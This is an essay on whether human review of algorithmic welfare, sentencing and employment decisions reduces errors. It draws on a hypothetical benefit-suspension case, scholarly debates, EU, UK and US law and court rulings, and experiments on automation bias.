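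A person can also find the missing fact. *Better together* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) describes a teacher who notices that a student keeps doing badly. She talks to the student, learns of difficulties such as having to care for siblings, and offers a later deadline or a different form of assessment. A calculation based on past marks would not have taken those difficulties into account.

Geddes (2022) argues in *The Death of the Legal Subject* that predictions drawn from whole populations conflict with the law's commitment to evaluating the individual. People generalise too, so the contrast is less sharp than it looks. When Weller believes the hospital's letter, he relies on the generalisation that hospitals seldom lie about course fees. His advantage is that he can choose which generalisation to apply after seeing the case.

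That freedom makes decisions less consistent, and it lets officials act on prejudice as well as on evidence like the hospital's letter. If Weller forgives the locked-out claimant and his colleague would not, her benefit depends on which of them opened the file. Binns also warns that agencies may apply human judgement unevenly, so that some people get individual justice and others get only the score. Alkhatib and Bernstein note that women are less likely to ask for exceptions, so a generous policy of granting them on request can still produce a bias. They also note that judges may dismiss cases against white defendants more often than cases against people of colour.

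### The case against a general right to a human decision

Huq considers several grounds for such a right. He thinks the evidence suggests that software is more accurate than people at tasks both can do, which undercuts the simplest ground, that people are more accurate. In 2018, under pressure from residents, Flint, Michigan, gave up a highly effective tool for finding defective water pipes and returned to human choices, which found them far less often.

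He is also unpersuaded that statistical evidence fails to treat people as individuals, though he thinks such evidence causes a real difficulty in one situation. Adapting an example from the philosopher Martin Smith, he imagines a laptop whose screensaver is blue 90% of the time. Its owner, who is out, believes the screen is blue because it usually is, while a friend walking past believes it because she sees it. Both beliefs may be reasonable, but only the friend's would have been different if the screen had been another colour.

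Huq sees no obvious objection to using the owner's kind of evidence for predictions. Governments rely on it when they require seat belts. Punishing people for past acts is different, because a penalty deters only if it depends on whether they committed them. An honest claimant and a dishonest one with the same recorded facts get the same fraud score, so a penalty based on the score alone gives neither a reason to be honest. Huq replies that deterrence is the state's concern and not the claimant's, that software can use individual evidence too, and that most current uses are predictions. The last reply is weak in Pickard's case because, although her score predicts what an investigator would find, the alleged fraud is in the past and the suspension effectively punishes her for it.

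Huq's main example of what discretion can do comes from American criminal courts. The federal sentencing guidelines, which he calls a very elementary algorithm, bound judges until the Supreme Court made them advisory in 2005. One study he cites found that differences in sentencing between judges then doubled, so that being assigned a harsh judge could add six months to a sentence. Another found that racial disparities increased, even after controlling for many characteristics of the offender and the crime.

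A disparity does not by itself prove that sentences got worse. Huq accepts that judging this would require a view of what punishment is for, and judges may have used their new freedom partly to consider factors that the guidelines ignored. But this cannot easily explain why judges moved further apart. When cases are assigned at random, differences between defendants should even out across judges over time, so a lasting gap between two judges must come largely from the judges themselves.

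A more modest right would give a human decision only to people the software has refused. Huq doubts that this would work either, because people who were correctly refused can appeal too. Alongside the Catherine Taylors, he imagines "Elizabeth Taylors" who have no good claim but tell a convincing story, and he expects wealth, knowledge and social class to predict who appeals. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* uses school grades as an example. If most complaints come from wealthy parents whose children deserved their low marks, and fallible reviewers give in to some of them, the number of wrong grades goes up.

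Huq would prefer a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", meaning one made by a tool that does not rely on flawed data and meets common standards of performance. He would direct review at the tool's overall record as well as at individual complaints. This might have corrected the treatment of course fees for everyone in the state, but it would not necessarily have helped Pickard in May. A score is calibrated in the statistical sense if 83 of every 100 claimants who score 0.83 turn out to be fraudulent. The other 17 are honest, and a perfectly calibrated tool with a threshold of 0.70 would still recommend suspending them.

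Huq's disagreement with Binns is narrower than their papers' titles suggest. Huq rejects machine decisions where there is too little historical data, where no measurable outcome captures what matters, or where the decision has an ethical component. He would presumably have a person decide the locked-out claimant's case. They differ more over routine predictions that are usually right but occasionally wrong because of an unexpected fact.

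### When review reduces errors

In those cases, let *e* be the share of the software's outputs that are wrong, *h* the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer overturns, and *f* the share of right outputs that she overturns. In a yes-or-no decision, overturning a wrong output corrects it and overturning a right one creates an error, so review reduces the number of errors only when *eh* > (1 − *e*)*f*.

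If software is wrong about 100 of 1,000 claims, and a reviewer overturns 40 per cent of the wrong outputs and 5 per cent of the right ones, she corrects 40 errors and creates 45 new ones, raising the total from 100 to 105. She has some skill, since she is eight times as likely to overturn a wrong output as a right one, but right outputs are nine times as common. Review reduces errors only if more than half of her overrides are correct, and here 40 of 85 are. Huq cites studies of probation officers whose overrides also made predictions less accurate.

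Counting errors treats them all as equally bad. Suppose that all 1,000 outputs are recommendations to suspend a payment. The 40 corrections then let honest families keep their food money, and the 45 new errors lead the agency to pay fraudulent claims. If *W* is again the harm of wrongly stopping a claim and *F* the harm of wrongly paying one, review does more good than harm when *ehW* > (1 − *e*)*fF*, which here requires *W* to be more than 1.125 times *F*. The agency's threshold implies that *W* is about 2.3 times *F*, so by its own values it should keep the reviewer, even though she increases the number of errors.

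In bail cases, the weighting can instead count against human review. If the outputs are recommendations to detain, and releasing a dangerous defendant is twice as bad as detaining a harmless one, the 45 new errors count as 90 against 40 corrections. Huq thinks much of the appeal of human review comes from forgetting the harm such errors do. Overturning a correct decision to detain may lead to a violent crime, and even overturning a correct denial of welfare may give an undeserving person money that a needier one could have had.

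The same reviewer also does worse as the software gets better. In the table, *h* stays at 40 per cent and *f* at 5 per cent, and only the software's error rate changes.

| Software's error rate | Errors before review, per 1,000 | Errors corrected | Errors created | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | 80 | 40 | 160 |
| 10% | 100 | 40 | 45 | 105 |
| 4% | 40 | 16 | 48 | 72 |
| 2% | 20 | 8 | 49 | 61 |

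The reviewer stops being useful once the error rate falls below about 11 per cent. At 2 per cent, she would have to be more than 49 times as likely to overturn a wrong output as a right one. In practice *h*, the share of wrong outputs she overturns, may change as well. If developers fix the obvious mistakes first, the rest may be hard for anybody to spot. But they could also be mostly broken-leg cases, which a careful reader can find, and then *h* would rise.

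An agency could improve the odds that a reviewer's changes are correct by sending the reviewer only doubtful cases. Huq considers letting only people just over the threshold appeal. Of 1,000 claims with a score of 0.73, about 270 are honest if the scores are calibrated, and the same reviewer would correct 108 errors and create about 37. However, Pickard's score of 0.83 might be too far above the threshold to qualify. A score near the threshold means that the recorded inputs leave room for doubt, but a broken leg is a fact outside those inputs and can turn up at any score.

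The agency might instead allow overrides only when the reviewer can cite a checkable fact in the file. This would probably reduce *f* more than *h*, because it would stop overrides based on handwriting but not those based on letters. But it would do little for the locked-out claimant, because even if her facts are easy to check, the official would still have to judge whether they excuse her.

### Language models that read the whole file

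Pickard's fraud score did not use the hospital's letter. A language model can read the letter, the bank summary and the renewal form together, connect the extra 1,400 dollars with the course fee, and recommend that the payment continue. If it reads every page of thirty files and Weller reads almost none, the broken-leg argument favours the model.

Language models also weaken the contrast that Alkhatib and Bernstein drew in 2019, when they had in mind classifiers whose decision boundary was fixed by training. A language model that receives the agency's policy along with the file can work through what is unusual about the case before it recommends anything, and it does not need retraining for each new kind of letter. It is also not obvious that such a model judges Pickard only by what happened to earlier claimants with the same features, which was Binns's complaint about even the most detailed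 scoring.

The model may still lack information about the siblings at home unless someone asks the claimant, although software can send questions too. A forged letter may read like a real one, so the Elizabeth Taylors are still a problem. And if the model catches most of the broken legs, its error rate falls and the reviewer moves down the table, where her overrides are more likely to do harm. Agencies can test this by giving models and caseworkers the same files, whose correct answers are known, and comparing their mistakes.

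The decision whether to forgive the locked-out claimant is harder to test, because there may be no agreed answer. A language model can argue well for either leniency or strictness, but the agency still has to choose how much leniency it wants and who may grant it. Corrêa and colleagues treat human involvement in such decisions as a political and moral choice that people might deliberately keep making even if full automation became possible.

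Susienka's *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026) defends that choice without claiming that people see more than software. She argues for a right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases, such as a life sentence or a refusal to pay for life-saving treatment, even if an AI system always reached the same conclusion as human experts. (She names Huq as an advocate of the right, although his article argues against it.) She says the person affected deserves a decision from someone who appreciates what it means for that particular life and takes responsibility for it. She adds that people who hand over such decisions lose some of their capacity for moral judgement.

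This argument holds however good the software becomes, but it is hardest to accept where the software is clearly more accurate. A patient may reasonably prefer a correct decision about his treatment to a mistaken one from a doctor who felt how serious it was. Susienka's view is stronger where the two are equally accurate, and an official must do a good deal to satisfy it. If stopping a family's food money counts as high stakes, Pickard could object to Weller's one-minute signature even if the suspension had been correct.

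## What laws and courts ask of the human decision-maker

An official who signs a decision after less than a minute may satisfy one law on human oversight and break another. Green collected 41 policy documents on the oversight of public-sector algorithms. Of these, 23 are passed or proposed laws, eight are official guidance, and ten concern risk scores in American criminal courts and child protection. He found three approaches, which differ in how much they require of the person.

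| Approach | Documents | Where it mostly appears | Typical wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict "solely" automated decisions | 20 | Passed and proposed laws | No decision "based solely on automated processing" (European Union) |
| Stress human discretion | 14 | Manuals, agency statements and court rulings on risk scores | Judges are "not required to follow" the score (a developer of bail software) |
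| Demand "meaningful" input | 7 | Official guidance | Decisions "subject to meaningful human review" (Washington State) |

Lawmakers give much the same reasons throughout. They expect a person to catch errors and bias, and to protect the rights and dignity of whoever the decision affects. When the European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in 2021, it called human oversight "strictly necessary" for limiting risks to fundamental rights and safety. According to Green, the documents rarely cite evidence that officials can do this, and those that do cite research mostly mention its warnings about over-reliance.

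### Limits on "solely" automated decisions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data-protection law, gives people a right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects or a similarly significant effect on them, as the loss of a food benefit would. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if the person has explicitly consented, or if EU or national law authorises the decision and safeguards the person's rights, freedoms and legitimate interests. In the first two cases, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result. A benefits agency would normally need the third exception, so an EU country's parliament could let software suspend payments by itself if the statute also protected claimants.

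Many countries have copied the idea. Green lists Argentina, Kenya, Mauritius and South Africa among those that prohibit solely automated decisions by default, while Brazil, Québec and Uganda allow them but require protections. Twelve of the laws in this group let people ask for a human to reconsider the decision.

Joan Pickard's case seems to fall outside Article 22, because a decision that Tom Weller signs is not "solely" automated. In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union made Article 22 harder to avoid in this way, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor SCHUFA score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It reasoned that the applicant would otherwise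 lack protection, because the bank could not explain the score, and SCHUFA could but would have no duty to.

If Pickard's agency bought its scores from a private firm and its caseworkers suspended nearly every claim the firm flagged, the firm's score could count as the decision, no matter who signed it. The ruling considers how far people rely on the score, which is a better test than whether a person was present. But the court did not define "draws strongly". In the SCHUFA case a low score almost always led to refusal, so it is hard to say whether the ruling would apply if officials departed from the score in a fifth of cases. It is also less clear how the ruling applies to an agency that computes scores itself for its own staff to use.

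A second ruling concerned the right to an explanation. An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing about ten euros a month because an automated check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her creditworthiness too low. In February 2025 the Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles applied to her data. A complicated formula does not meet this requirement, but telling her how far different data would have changed the result may be enough. If the firm claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give it to a data-protection authority or a court, which weighs the firm's interest in secrecy against her right to an explanation. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi had concluded in 2017 that the GDPR guaranteed only a general account of how a system works. Under the 2025 ruling, a claimant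 in Pickard's position could learn that 1,400 dollars in March had pushed her over the threshold.

She might lose that right because Weller signed the decision. In three judgments of April 2023 on the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled that the right to this information applies only to solely automated decisions. In *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a Dutch commentary on the judgments, Metikoš (2023) objects that an algorithm can play a crucial part in a decision that a person formally takes, and that the people affected need an explanation then too. He prefers the view of the Austrian data-protection authority, which in 2020 granted such a request although the decision was not fully automated. Under the Amsterdam ruling, an agency that adds a reviewer for accountability can owe the claimant less explanation than before. Article 86 of the final AI Act partly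 fixes this by giving people affected by most kinds of high-risk system a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, even if an official made it.

Article 22 may itself change, because the European Commission proposed new wording in November 2025 in a package called the Digital Omnibus. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights organisations, objects that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. The proposed text lists the situations in which solely automated decisions are allowed, and it would let a company treat such a decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. Member states' delegations were due to examine the Council of the European Union's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) on 27 February 2026. The change does not appear to have become law since.

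### Discretion as the safeguard

The second approach keeps the algorithm and points to the official's freedom to ignore it. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, scores calls to its child-protection hotline by the likelihood that a child will later be removed from home. The county stresses that supervisors "have full discretion over call screening decisions" and has argued that the tool should do little unintended harm because workers are willing to use that discretion. Northpointe, which developed the COMPAS risk score for criminal courts, acknowledged that the score can be wrong and advised agencies to encourage staff to override it.

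Courts have accepted this argument. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to two charges in Wisconsin, and the judge mentioned his high COMPAS scores when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis objected that he could not examine the company's secret method and that a score based on groups told the court nothing about him as an individual. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence in *State v. Loomis*. It held that judges could consider the score because they had discretion over how to use it. However, they could not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and they had to give independent reasons for the sentence. The court also required every report containing a score to include warnings about the tool.

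The court added that Loomis would have received the same sentence without the score. Green finds this circular, because a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences. The court did name some uses for the score, such as setting the conditions of probation. But it also allowed judges to use the score to divert low-risk offenders from prison, which is hard to reconcile with its rule that the score must not determine who goes there. A judge learns from the warnings that the tool may overstate risk, but not whether it has done so for a particular defendant or what to do with his high score.

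Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which binds federal agencies, requires more human involvement in decisions with greater impact. In the 2021 version that Green quotes, decisions with a "high" or "very high" impact required specific points at which a person could intervene, and "the final decision must be made by a human". At the two lower levels, software could decide without direct human involvement. The levels depended largely on how long a decision's effects last and how easily they can be reversed. This is a sensible way to allocate officials' time, but a suspended benefit is formally easy to reverse, so an agency could plausibly have assigned the decision that left Pickard without food money for seven weeks to one of the two lower levels.

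### What counts as meaningful

The third approach grew out of the weakness in the word "solely". The EU's data-protection regulators, in guidance on Article 22, wrote that oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The UK Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data-protection law there, warned that rubber-stamping a decision does not take it outside Article 22. Green draws three requirements from these and similar documents. Reviewers must have the competence and authority to disagree with the algorithm, they must understand how it works, and they must weigh all the relevant information rather than simply depend on the algorithm's advice. Weller had the authority to disagree, but he did not meet the third requirement and probably did not meet the second.

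The UK has since put the word "meaningful" into a statute. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and anyone judging this must consider how far the decision rests on profiling. Ministers can specify by regulation which kinds of involvement count. This makes British law clearer than before about when human review is only a formality. But the Act also gives organisations less reason to use such review, because it relaxes the old restriction on automated decisions. They may now generally make significant decisions by software alone if they inform people, hear their side and provide human intervention on request. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records.

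Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The article also explicitly requires that they be enabled to remain aware of automation bias, particularly when a system gives recommendations. Another article requires organisations that use such systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. High-risk uses include deciding who gets essential public benefits, so a European version of Pickard's agency would probably have to comply.

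For systems that identify people at a distance from their faces or other biometric data, Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement in policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. Those are the fields where a false match can do the most harm. Experiments would be needed to show whether a second reviewer catches much that the first has missed. None of these duties applies yet, because an amendment to the Act postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits and policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026).

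### The Uber cases

The most detailed judicial examination of a human in the loop concerns a private company, Uber, which closed the accounts of four drivers for alleged fraud. Uber said that software had flagged the drivers, that a specialist team had then investigated, and that two employees had to agree before it closed an account. The Amsterdam District Court accepted this explanation in 2021 and found meaningful human intervention, according to the law firm De Clercq.

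The Court of Appeal reached a different conclusion for three of the drivers on 4 April 2023. It held that the review was "not… much more than a purely symbolic act", as translated by the London barristers' chambers Fountain Court. The two signatures were not enough, because Uber had not shown what the people who signed did. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the judgment, Uber gave no examples or figures for cases in which its Kraków team had contacted a driver after a warning and then decided on the basis of the conversation. The fourth driver lost on this point. Uber had interviewed him before closing his account, and BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* says the court found that this made actual human intervention sufficiently plausible.

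So the court looked for evidence that a review would leave. Weller's agency would struggle to produce any, since Weller asked Pickard nothing and wrote nothing down. But an interview is not conclusive evidence either, because an employee could listen politely for ten minutes and then follow the software. The fourth driver's interview does not show that anything he said could have saved his account.

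The drivers who won were also entitled to information about how Uber had reached its decisions, and the court held that trade secrecy did not justify withholding all of it. In October 2023, a court found that Uber had not complied and imposed a penalty of 584,000 euros (Eurofound, 2023).

In August 2026 the Dutch data-protection authority fined Uber 824,990,000 euros for breaching Article 22 and for telling drivers too little about profiling. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covers events between 2018 and 2022, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" in temporary suspensions for suspected fraud and in suspensions and closures for low ratings, according to *Automated decisions* (2026) from CNIL, its French counterpart.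 The case was therefore simpler than the 2023 judgment, because the authority did not need to decide how much review is enough. Uber disputes the findings. In a Reuters report republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, it said that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it did not close those accounts permanently without human review. It has appealed, and no court has finally ruled on the fine. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided a different Uber case in January 2026, which Eurofound (2026) describes as a dispute over whether drivers are employees.

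An Australian tribunal has come closer to saying what the person must do. In 2026 a Full Bench of the Fair Work Commission ordered Uber Eats to reinstate a driver whose account it had deactivated. The Full Bench held that under the official code for such deactivations, the company should weigh the factors for and against, and that only "a human actor" can do that, according to HRD's *Uber Eats ordered to reinstate driver as automated dismissal fails Fair Work*.

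All these disputes concern decisions that a person could have made with enough time. A collective action brought against Uber in the Netherlands in 2026 concerns decisions too numerous for people to make individually. The writ, WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, alleges that Uber breaches Article 22 when its software decides which driver gets a ride and what the ride pays. Uber rejects the claims, according to MLex's *Uber faces GDPR lawsuit over AI pay algorithm for drivers in UK* (2026). If the claim succeeds, Uber would presumably have to change the system or find an exception that covers it, because having employees review every ride would not be practical.

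### Green's two criticisms

Green first criticizes these policies for requiring people to do something they mostly cannot do. Limits on "solely" automated decisions do not cover many of the systems that cause public anger, because a judge or caseworker already signs off on the decision. They also give agencies a reason to add a token reviewer to systems that have none. He published this in 2022, before the SCHUFA judgment and the Uber appeal, which both make adding a token reviewer riskier. Those rulings have less effect on his objection to review after the decision, which is that it puts the burden on people who have already been harmed, many of whom do not know they can ask for a review.

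He argues that policies relying on discretion fail because officials who are free to override an algorithm tend to use that freedom badly. He argues that each requirement for meaningful review also falls short, because most officials already have authority to disagree, explanations can make people trust wrong advice more, and automation bias persists despite training and explicit instructions to check. Experiments and agency records can test these claims, but the results differ between settings.

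He also argues, without relying on any particular experiment, that agencies adopt algorithms because they predict better than staff, and then ask the same staff to check the predictions. He thinks evaluating a prediction is harder than making one. This seems true of a caseworker who has the same six inputs as the software and must guess whether a score of 0.83 is too high. It is less convincing when the reviewer has information the software lacks. Weller, for example, could read the letter from a hospital without being better than the model at predicting fraud.

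Green is more persuasive in arguing against the idea that frequent disagreement proves review is real. Some of the European and British guidance warns that if officials agree with a system too often, their decisions may count as solely automated. Suppose a regulator expected reviewers to override a tenth of all recommendations, and the software was wrong in 2 per cent of cases. Reviewers would have to overturn 100 of every 1,000 recommendations, but only 20 would be wrong, so at least 80 of their changes would replace a right answer with a wrong one. If a system does need that many corrections, Green says, the agency should improve it or stop using it.

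His second criticism is that the promise of human oversight makes bad systems look acceptable. Austria's public employment service, for example, used an algorithm to help decide what support to give job seekers. The service praised the algorithm as objective and precise, but called it a mere "second opinion" when critics objected. An agency that can describe its software both ways can take credit when the software is right and blame an employee when it is wrong. After Detroit police arrested a man on a false facial-recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work rather than the software, although he had said the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time.

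Green adds that some systems would be illegitimate even with perfect reviewers. If a city uses facial recognition almost entirely to investigate Black residents, checking each match more carefully makes the practice more accurate without making it fair, and may make it harder to oppose. His examples show officials using human review as a defence, but they cannot show how many of these systems an agency would have abandoned without that defence.

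### Green's alternative: institutional oversight

Green would move the main check to before an agency adopts an algorithm. Under his proposal, which he calls institutional oversight, the agency first writes a report justifying its plan. The public or an elected body then reviews the report, and the agency may not use the algorithm without approval.

The report must show that the algorithm should be used in the decision at all. Some uses would be banned outright, and Green notes that scholars and communities want to ban uses such as facial recognition and predictive policing. For the rest, the agency considers how much individual discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is, given the stakes. A trustworthy algorithm could make decisions that need little discretion, with people supervising at most. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy,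 people should decide alone. In mixed cases, people would decide by default, and the algorithm could help only to the extent that rigorous research had shown a benefit.

An agency that wants people and software to work together must also show that the combination works. Green suggests starting with laypeople in a laboratory, which is quick and cheap, and then testing the officials who will use the system. After adoption, the agency would keep tracking when officials override the software, for example to see whether overrides differ by race. None of the 41 policies he reviewed required testing the human and the algorithm together before deployment.

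Green cites Cambridge, Massachusetts, as an example of public review. Since 2018, city departments there have had to report on any surveillance technology they want to use, discuss the report at an open meeting and get the council's approval. State and federal agencies could publish their plans for comment, as they do with new regulations.

At Pickard's agency, this process would have shown the 0.70 threshold and the decision to search only for overpayments to people who could object. A pilot with real caseworkers might also have revealed that they have no time for letters when they handle thirty files in a morning. It would have been harder to settle how much discretion a fraud suspension needs, because the agency would call the question a prediction and a welfare lawyer would say it includes judging a household's circumstances. The council's review could itself become a formality, particularly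 if councillors have only the agency's own report to rely on.

The proposal also sets a stricter standard for algorithms than for people. An agency would have to prove that a new tool improves decisions, but not that its existing caseworkers decide well. If the caseworkers wrongly suspend more families than the tool would, more families are harmed while the agency gathers evidence. Green rightly answers that an agency can reject a tool and still reform in other ways, but the proposal does not require it to do so.

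### Making "meaningful" testable

Green criticises policies for requiring meaningful oversight without a standard for recognising it. One reply is that lawmakers and courts can supply the standard. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal did so by asking for examples and numbers, without giving a formal definition.

California has gone further in employment law. Governor Newsom vetoed an earlier bill in 2025, according to Crowell & Moring's *California SB 947 ("No Robo Bosses Act")* (2026), but he signed SB 947 on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. Under the text printed in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), employers may not discipline or dismiss anyone by relying solely on an automated system. If they rely on one "primarily", a person must corroborate the decision, using the data behind the output or other evidence such as personnel files, work samples and witness interviews. The employer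 may not use the output for the decision if that person cannot corroborate it or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. The employee must also receive a notice naming a contact and can ask for a description of their own data.

Once it is shown in a legal proceeding that an employer used such a system for a disciplinary decision, the law also puts the burden on the employer to prove that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. An employer with no record of a review will find this difficult. However, the penalty is only $500 per violation, although courts can order other remedies. The statute also does not say when reliance becomes "primary".

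A more serious weakness is that SB 947 lets the reviewer corroborate an output with the data behind it. If a similar law covered benefits, Weller could have opened the bank summary, confirmed that an extra 1,400 dollars arrived in March and declared the score corroborated. That check would have missed the mistake, which was to treat a real payment as wages. A stricter law would require the reviewer to look for evidence that the software had not used. As it stands, SB 947 covers public employers, so if Weller worked in California it would protect him from dismissal based on an unchecked productivity score, but it would not help Pickard.

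Legislators could also test the results of review directly by having an agency slip files with known errors into a caseworker's queue and count how many he catches. If Weller missed all twenty planted errors, and they were typical of the real ones, the agency could be 95 per cent confident that he catches fewer than about 14 per cent of wrong recommendations. Checking a random sample of his overrides would show how often he replaces a right recommendation with a wrong one. With an estimate of the software's error rate, the agency could then work out whether his review reduces errors.

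Green could accept most of this, because his own proposal requires evidence that people can oversee the system. The main difference is that a court examines human review after someone has lost an income, while Green wants the evidence before anyone loses one. Planted errors could serve both purposes, but an agency can plant only the kinds of mistake that somebody has already thought of. This limit matters for the broken-leg argument, because a caseworker who catches every disguised course fee may still not know what to do about the claimant whose sister locked her out.

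## Laboratory experiments on over-reliance and on being held to account

Planting errors to see how many a person catches is a standard method in psychology laboratories. Much of the research on automation bias builds on the flight simulation with eighty undergraduates mentioned earlier, which Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) described in *Does automation bias decision-making?*

### The flight task

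Each student flew eight flights of just over eight minutes. The most demanding task was to keep a symbol on a moving target with a joystick. Meanwhile, the student had to press a button whenever a gauge moved into its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half the students also had an automated aid, which displayed a message for each event showing which button to press.

These students knew that the aid could fail and the instruments could not, so they could catch any of the aid's mistakes by glancing at the gauges or the map, whereas Tom Weller would have had to read a letter to catch a mistake.

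When the aid gave no message, students who had it missed 41 per cent of the events, compared with 3 per cent of the same events for students without it. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it 65 per cent of the time. Only one student resisted all six wrong instructions, and almost a quarter followed every one. The table gives the average number of events students handled correctly, calculated from Skitka's report to NASA. Students without the aid had no wrong instructions to follow, so those six events count as correct for them.

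| Type of event | Events | Correct with the aid | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid gave the right message | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Aid gave no message | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Aid gave a wrong message | 6 | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The aid helped overall. Students who had it handled about eleven more events correctly when it was right and about six fewer when it failed. The unaided students did better only on the twelve events where the aid failed. However, the abstract of the 1999 article says that people without the aid outperformed those with it, and Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) called the result alarming for cockpit design.

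If the aid could have pressed the buttons itself, it would have handled 88 of the 100 events correctly. The students who supervised it averaged 88.7, although the screen showed everything they needed to beat the aid. They made up for an average of 5.6 of its 12 failures but mishandled about five of the 88 events it got right, perhaps because they were busy with the joystick.

### Why people miss what is in front of them

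On average, the students underrated the aid. They guessed that it announced 81 per cent of events and that 82 per cent of its instructions were right, when the true figure for both was 94 per cent. Telling caseworkers how often the software is wrong may therefore do little to make them check it.

In an interview with Aviation Today, Skitka offered several other explanations. People like to take shortcuts, and they tend to defer to a computer as they would to an authority. They also work less hard and feel less responsible in a group than alone, and they may treat the computer as another member of the group. The students' questionnaires give this last idea some support. Those who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility followed more of its wrong instructions, with a correlation of 0.66. However, they answered after the flights, so some may have been describing what they had just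 done.

A person who follows a computer's wrong instruction may not have looked at the gauges, or may have looked and believed the computer instead. Skitka tried to find out which by giving seventy students a written story, so that nobody could overlook the evidence. In the story, a pilot hears a bang and smells smoke. The computer shows that engine 1 is on fire, but the gauges show that engine 2 is failing. Each student chose which engine to shut down in eighteen versions of the story, which varied how reliable the computer and the gauges were and how far away the nearest airport was. On average, the students had no preference for the computer, and they mostly chose whichever source was more reliable. Skitka concluded that people in the flight task had failed to look at the gauges.

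That cannot be the whole explanation, because *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) cites research in which some people checked the necessary information and still followed the wrong advice. The story also made the choice unusually easy, because it stated how reliable both sources were and gave the reader nothing else to do.

Experience does not remove the problem either. In another experiment that Aviation Today describes, pilots on a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco received a false message that an engine was on fire. Researchers had reminded them beforehand of five other signs of an engine fire. Nearly all the pilots shut the engine down. Afterward, they wrote on a questionnaire that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that, without other signs, it would be safer to leave the engine running. Weller might likewise give the right answer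 in a training course and then sign the next file without reading it.

In 2010, the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey combined such findings in an account based on attention. People have limited attention, and when they have several jobs at once they shift it to whichever job seems to need it. A reliable aid seems to need very little, and each time someone skips a check and nothing goes wrong, they have less reason to check the next time, so they check less and less until the aid fails. Attention can also lapse while someone is looking straight at the evidence, which would explain why some people open the right document and still miss the error. On this account, omission and commission errors have largely the same cause, and experts make them too.

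Some of this neglect may be a sensible use of time. If a careful reading takes ten minutes and 2 per cent of recommendations are wrong, even a reviewer who catches every error spends more than eight hours, on average, to find one. Those hours would be worth it to Joan Pickard, but a caseworker with a queue gets almost no reward for reading the other forty-nine files.

Tech Policy Press' *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* applies a similar idea to government, arguing that systems introduced to save time can make officials more likely to defer to them. In *The Efficiency-Accountability Tradeoff in AI Integration* (2024), the psychologist Nicolas Spatola used two experiments to argue that ready answers build reliance over time. People solved reasoning problems with a chatbot's help, and those who received answers relied on it more than those who received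 only instructions for working the problem out. In the second experiment, the chatbot began to give wrong guidance, and people who were used to direct answers then did worse. The results support his claim over a series of puzzles, but experiments this short cannot show whether reliance keeps growing over months of casework or levels off after the first week.

### Accountable for what

The argument that a person should answer for each decision depends on the assumption that people take more care when they expect questions. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this by making students accountable for different parts of a similar flight task. Students accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation-related errors. Accountability for fast responses or good joystick tracking did not have this effect.

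The attention account predicts this result. A student who expects questions about her tracking has a reason to watch the target but no extra reason to watch the gauges. Similarly, if Weller's manager reviews only how many files he closes, the reviews give him no extra reason to attend to the letters and may even distract him from them.

Professional pilots responded differently. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that accountability imposed by the experimenters had no significant effect on pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits, but the pilots' own sense of accountability did matter. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* likewise reports that students and commercial pilots who saw themselves as accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. This may not be cause and effect, since a conscientious pilot would probably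 both feel accountable and check the instruments. Pilots also answer to an airline and a regulator every working day, so an experimenter's questions may add little. The same could be true of a caseworker whose decisions are already open to appeal.

Mosier and colleagues also found that pilots describing their decisions tended to remember expected cues that had never appeared. This is a problem for any system that relies on asking people afterward what they checked. Weller could tell the appeal official in good faith that something in the bank summary had confirmed the software's suspicion when nothing in it had.

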